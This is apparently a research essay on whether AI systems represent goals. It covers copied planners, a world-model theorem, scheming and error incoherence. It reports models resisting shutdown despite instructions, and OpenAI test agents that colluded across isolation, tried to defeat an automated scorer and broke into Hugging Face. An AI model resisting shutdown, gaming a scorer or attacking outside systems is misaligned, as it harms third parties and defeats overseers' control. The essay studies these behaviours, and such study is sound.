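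This last step needs further support. Success at long tasks shows that a system can handle the difficulties such tasks usually involve, but human attempts to stop it may not be among them. A delivery robot can go round crates for years and still stop whenever a person raises a hand. A later review of Soares's post says that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. The reviewer also suggests that an AI's wants might be structured so that they don't lead it to turn against people in new situations, and that people could choose not to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own. All of these seem possible in principle, though the reviewer expects each to be difficult.

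### A planner copied without its goal list

Suppose engineers use a planner like STRIPS to steer a robot that delivers samples to the laboratory. They run the planner in many situations, record which action it chooses in each, and train a network to choose the same actions. Then they delete the planner and its goal list. If the network copies the planner well, the robot delivers samples about as reliably as before.

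One day a chemical leak closes the laboratory, and staff put up barriers to keep robots out. If the recorded situations included blocked corridors, the copy will go round any barrier that leaves a way through. It may also resist interruption. If the planner used to back away when someone reached for the robot, because a robot can't make deliveries while someone is holding it, the copy will back away from staff who try to switch it off. Staff could have redirected the planner by replacing the destination in its goal list. The copy is harder to redirect because it has no such list.

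The copy is also harder than the planner to adapt to new conditions, such as slippery floors, because it has to be retrained. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses the term "cached optimization" for the results of optimisation that heuristics can store. The copy relies on such stored results, so it is most dangerous in conditions like those in the recording.

Researchers have built copies of this kind, such as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made a simpler one. They wrote an optimizer that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and trained transformers of various sizes to predict its next step. They then let each network continue from its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and a larger share of their remaining error came from inconsistency rather than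 from heading consistently for the wrong place. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep up a long, coherent series of steps.

These experiments show that a network can learn goal-directed behaviour by imitation, but they do not show that the network lacks a goal representation. A network that imitates a planner may learn a useful representation of the destination, just as the Sokoban networks learned to represent targets and plans. Deleting the goal list removes one representation, but training may have created another.

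### How large a table would have to be

We can be sure that a table, unlike a network, contains no goal representation. Suppose 40 things can independently go wrong on the robot's route, such as a locked door or a broken lift. A complete table needs a row for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, which is about 1.1 trillion rows.

At one byte per row, this table would fit on an ordinary disk. A planner that solved a million cases a second could fill it in about 13 days. But each additional obstacle doubles the number of rows, so with 80 obstacles the same planner would need about 38 billion years.

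Systems that learn from examples reach the limit much sooner. Even a billion different examples would cover less than 0.1% of the combinations of 40 obstacles. If a system trained on them can handle most of the other combinations, it must be computing its actions from something more compact than a list of stored answers.

A system can get around many obstacles without representing a goal. If each obstacle has its own detour and the detours never interfere with one another, one rule per obstacle is enough, such as "if the lift is broken, take the stairs". Sometimes a single rule is enough for all of them. A robot that always keeps the wall on its left will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, without representing the exit or a route. The hunting spider *Portia* also manages complicated detours with a simple rule.

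Rules like these become less useful when obstacles interact. The way round a locked door might lead to the broken lift, and the way round the lift might lead back to the door. Among 40 obstacles, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three that could conflict. An engineer could write an extra rule for every conflict, but the list would grow towards the size of the full table. A search that uses a map and a destination can handle all of them. The size of the table a system would otherwise need is therefore some evidence that it represents a goal, and the evidence is strongest when the system copes with obstacles that interact in many ways.

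### What a general agent must know about the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more precise result about what flexible agents must have learned in *General agents contain world models*. A world model, as they define it, is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the complete state and has at least two actions available. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's policy receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the storeroom and then to the lift, or a choice between several sequences. The depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence the agent can handle.

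For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate a world model from such an agent's policy alone. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate from the policy, then

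|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a sticky door opens 80% of the time when the robot pushes it, and δ is again 0.2.

| Depth n of the goals that the agent can handle | Largest possible error in the estimate for the door |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 percentage points |
| 51 | 9 percentage points |
| 201 | 4.5 percentage points |
| 801 | 2.2 percentage points |

The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and seeing which it chooses. For instance, the robot might have to push the door ten times and either get through more than *k* times or get through *k* times or fewer. Its first move shows which option it has chosen. When *k* is 7, the best choice is "more than 7", which succeeds 68% of the time, but when *k* is 8, the best choice is "8 or fewer", which succeeds 62% of the time. An observer who sees an optimal robot switch at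 this point can infer, without seeing the door, that it opens between about 74% and 84% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

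#### Why the theorem does not imply a stored goal

The theorem is about a model of the environment, and the goal is one of the policy's inputs. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure, which derives a world model from a policy and its goals, with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. An agent that meets their conditions has to respond to the goals people give it, much as a language-model agent responds to its prompt, but it need not store a goal of its own.

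The copied planner doesn't meet the conditions, because it heads for the laboratory whatever anyone asks. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to its case. They showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The causal model is also knowledge of the world, not a stored goal.

The word "contain" in the title also needs care, because Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof applies however the agent works, even if the agent is an enormous table with a row for every history and goal. One could calculate the door's behaviour from such a table, though no process inside the machine does so, just as one can trace the laboratory's location from the table robot's turns. The theorem therefore doesn't show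 that the agent represents the world in the stricter sense of "representation", which requires use.

It is still a stronger result than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that a controller of a certain kind has a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state. Their own theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent sees only in part, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up. Also, agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action don't have to learn a world model.

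The theorem matters for safety because it suggests that an agent able to carry out many long tasks has learned a lot about how to change the world. An accurate world model could in principle help the agent pursue any well-defined objective, but that knowledge doesn't determine which objective the agent will pursue when nobody gives it one.

### Xu's conjectures about behaviour and mechanism

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu conjectures that an agent that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have an internal goal and a process that optimises for it. If the agent is efficient, he expects it to do a lot of explicit optimisation. If it is reliable, he expects the optimisation process to work in a wide range of environments. He makes these conjectures "given certain assumptions", and suggests that the goals might have to be complicated enough and the environment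 diverse enough.

Xu's analogy between deterministic and nondeterministic machines is a reason to take the conjectures seriously. Turning a nondeterministic machine into an equivalent deterministic one usually makes it exponentially larger. A machine with 40 states may need a deterministic replacement with up to 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion, the same as the number of rows in the robot's table. Two mechanisms can therefore behave identically but differ enormously in size, so a system's size is evidence of how it works.

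However, the conjecture about explicit representation concerns *simple* goals, and Xu himself asks whether these are easier to approximate with heuristics. If they are, a system with a simple goal has less need to represent it. The wall-following robot, for example, has the simple goal of leaving the maze. The conjectures seem more plausible for goals that require a different plan in each situation.

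Shimi, who had reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, broadly agreed with the conjectures for agents that are competent and general enough. But he objected to Xu's example of two maze-solvers that behave alike, one using heuristics and the other searching. He thought they would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing, and differ in some others. If so, testing an agent in more unusual mazes would give better evidence about its mechanism.

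None of this is proof, because cached optimisation remains possible and nobody knows how much of it a large network can hold. It is reasonable to expect very flexible systems to represent something about the outcomes they pursue, but failing to find such a representation does not show that a system is harmless.

### Scheming requires reasoning about a later outcome

It is harder to see how a system without a goal representation could be a schemer. Carlsmith argues that scheming requires explicit instrumental reasoning (reasoning about means to an end). A schemer behaves well during training only because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later, and it must be ready to stop once good behaviour no longer serves that end. The heuristics behind its good behaviour therefore can't be, in his words, "fully hard-coded".

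Engineers could record the actions of an AI that behaves well under supervision and seizes control when unsupervised, then put those actions in a table. The table wouldn't scheme in Carlsmith's sense, but it would do the same damage. Its conduct, though, would come from the original schemer. If ordinary training rewards only good behaviour, it gives a system no examples of later betrayal to learn from. Reasoning from a goal is one way an AI could arrive at harmful conduct that nobody trained into it.

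Carlsmith also thinks that scheming may require more goal-directedness than the tasks an AI learns in training. His example is AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft. It is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but it is brittle in other ways. To play well *as part of a strategy for gaining power*, it would have to be much more goal-directed than it is. Someone who sees an AI do well in training can say only that its policy gets high reward there, without predicting what it will do in other conditions. Calling the AI a schemer adds a detailed theory of its reasoning.

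According to Carlsmith, many arguments about AI risk rely on a theory of this kind. For example, one argument is that AIs with very different goals would all seek power, because power is useful for most goals. This assumes that the AIs reason about how to get what they want. Carlsmith thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the likelier ways thinking about AI safety might be substantially misguided.

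A system can gather resources out of habit, or because it has worked out that they would serve some further end. The two can look the same in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, a brittle habit may stop working, whereas a system that reasons can find other resources. This difference qualifies the claim that the worrying conduct consists of dispositions.

### Which harms need which kind of goal

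Harms can be sorted by the least that a system would have to contain in order to cause them.

| Harm | What the system needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Going round familiar barriers, or backing away from a person who tries to switch it off | No goal representation | A copied policy can include these responses |
| Using up resources through a fixed routine | No goal representation | Each step can trigger the next, as when three programs keep a shelf full of vials |
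| Overcoming many new obstacles that interact | Probably some goal representation | Separate rules for every combination would be too numerous |
| Behaving well now to gain power later | Some goal representation | Present behaviour depends on a calculation about a later outcome |
| Putting all its abilities at a thief's service after one small edit | A goal slot, or a written goal that works like one | A single change has to redirect the rest of the system |

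An AI wouldn't need a goal slot to escape human control in any of the ways this table lists. Messy goal-directedness doesn't rule out scheming, because a distributed representation of the goal could be enough for it. A slot matters more for misuse, because it makes a system easy to redirect.

The harms in the top rows can still be serious. A copied policy in control of a chemical plant could do more damage than a scheming program that can only play chess. A habit that fails in new conditions may still do all its harm in familiar ones.

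The time over which a system pursues an outcome also matters, but Xu treats it as separate from how goal-directed the system is. He points out that the internal difference between a short-sighted and a far-sighted agent can be a single number, the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 0.003% of its value with a factor of 0.9 and about 90% with a factor of 0.999. An inspector who found the same goal in both agents could miss the difference that makes one more dangerous.

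### Incoherent failures

An AI can also cause harm without being directed at any outcome. Hägele and colleagues asked whether the failures of capable models look more like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the intended one, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to another. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error.

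| Where the robot leaves the samples | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 metres to the right | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 metres to the left or right, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| At the door or 6 metres to the right, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and each model usually answered each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Even on a single science question, a model's longer answers were more incoherent than its shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

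Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or increased, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. An agent in the real world often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

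This is good evidence that these models' mistakes on hard tasks were often inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they had no unintended goals. The measure compares each result with the *intended* answer, so it can miss the consistent pursuit of something else. Suppose an agent always tries to finish as quickly as possible, and so picks one of four answers at random. Its errors would look highly incoherent even though it pursues speed every time.

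Hägele and colleagues also believe that the objectives in their tasks were well specified. They worry that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, errors from that objective would come to dominate as the model improves. The models they tested date from 2025, so the results may not describe newer agents that have learned to work for days.

### Models that resist shutdown

Other experiments address the gap in Soares's argument by testing whether models treat an attempt to stop them as an obstacle. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) gave models tasks and tested whether they would interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down. Some did so in up to 97% of cases (95% confidence interval: 96% to 98%), despite explicit instructions not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to follow this instruction when it was in the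 system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

The result shows that the models were disposed to resist in those test conditions, but not why. They might have represented their own survival as a goal, or they might have been trying to finish the task. Training might also have given them a habit of removing whatever interrupts their work.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports the explanation that a model resists shutdown because it is trying to complete its task. Its interpretability team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test environment from Palisade Research, where models had previously resisted shutdown. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

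The two findings are compatible. An instruction not to interfere may not specify what a model should do when obeying would prevent it from finishing its task, whereas a statement of priority does. The experiments also involved different models, and a clearer prompt that works for one may not work for another.

A further test would be to announce the shutdown after the model has finished its last task. A model that had resisted only to complete its work would no longer have a reason to resist, but a model that wanted to survive would still have one. The motive makes no difference to an operator who needs to stop a system immediately. It matters for preventing future resistance, because clearer priorities might fix a misunderstanding but would not remove a goal of self-preservation.

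### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, which OpenAI had not authorised.

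About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. This was the motive agents mentioned most often in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain access that the group could share. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside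 their task, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The behaviour meets Soares's definition of wanting to a considerable degree. Over several days, agents tried one approach after another to the same end and kept working when one failed. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that long tasks produce only aimless failures. It doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who describe averages over many attempts and note that active correction can stop variance from building up. The agents on the board shared their results and repeated one another's experiments, which may have corrected some of their errors.

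There is also evidence that represented beliefs guided the agents. They had found a dishonest way to obtain answers the scorer would have accepted, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up this check, yet many agents kept looking for ways around it when they could simply have submitted their answers. To predict this, an observer has to know what the agents *thought* the scorer did, because a habit of doing whatever would really earn a pass does not explain it.

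The agents' goal is less clear. If each one only wanted to pass its own test, it should not have taken risks for the others, yet some accepted a high chance of failing so that the group could learn about the scorer. They may have had a more general goal of defeating scorers, a tendency to help other agents, or a learned tendency to persist in whatever the group was doing. The agents mention several of these kinds of aims in their written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them.

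Wijk and colleagues had so much text to analyse that they had to rely heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. Their brief also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. To narrow down the possible goals, researchers could give agents of the same kind tasks that they can solve honestly, or tell them that nobody will score the result, and see which ones still join a group that is trying to cheat. They could also look for a state in the network that represents passing the test, and test whether changing it makes the agents stop cheating.
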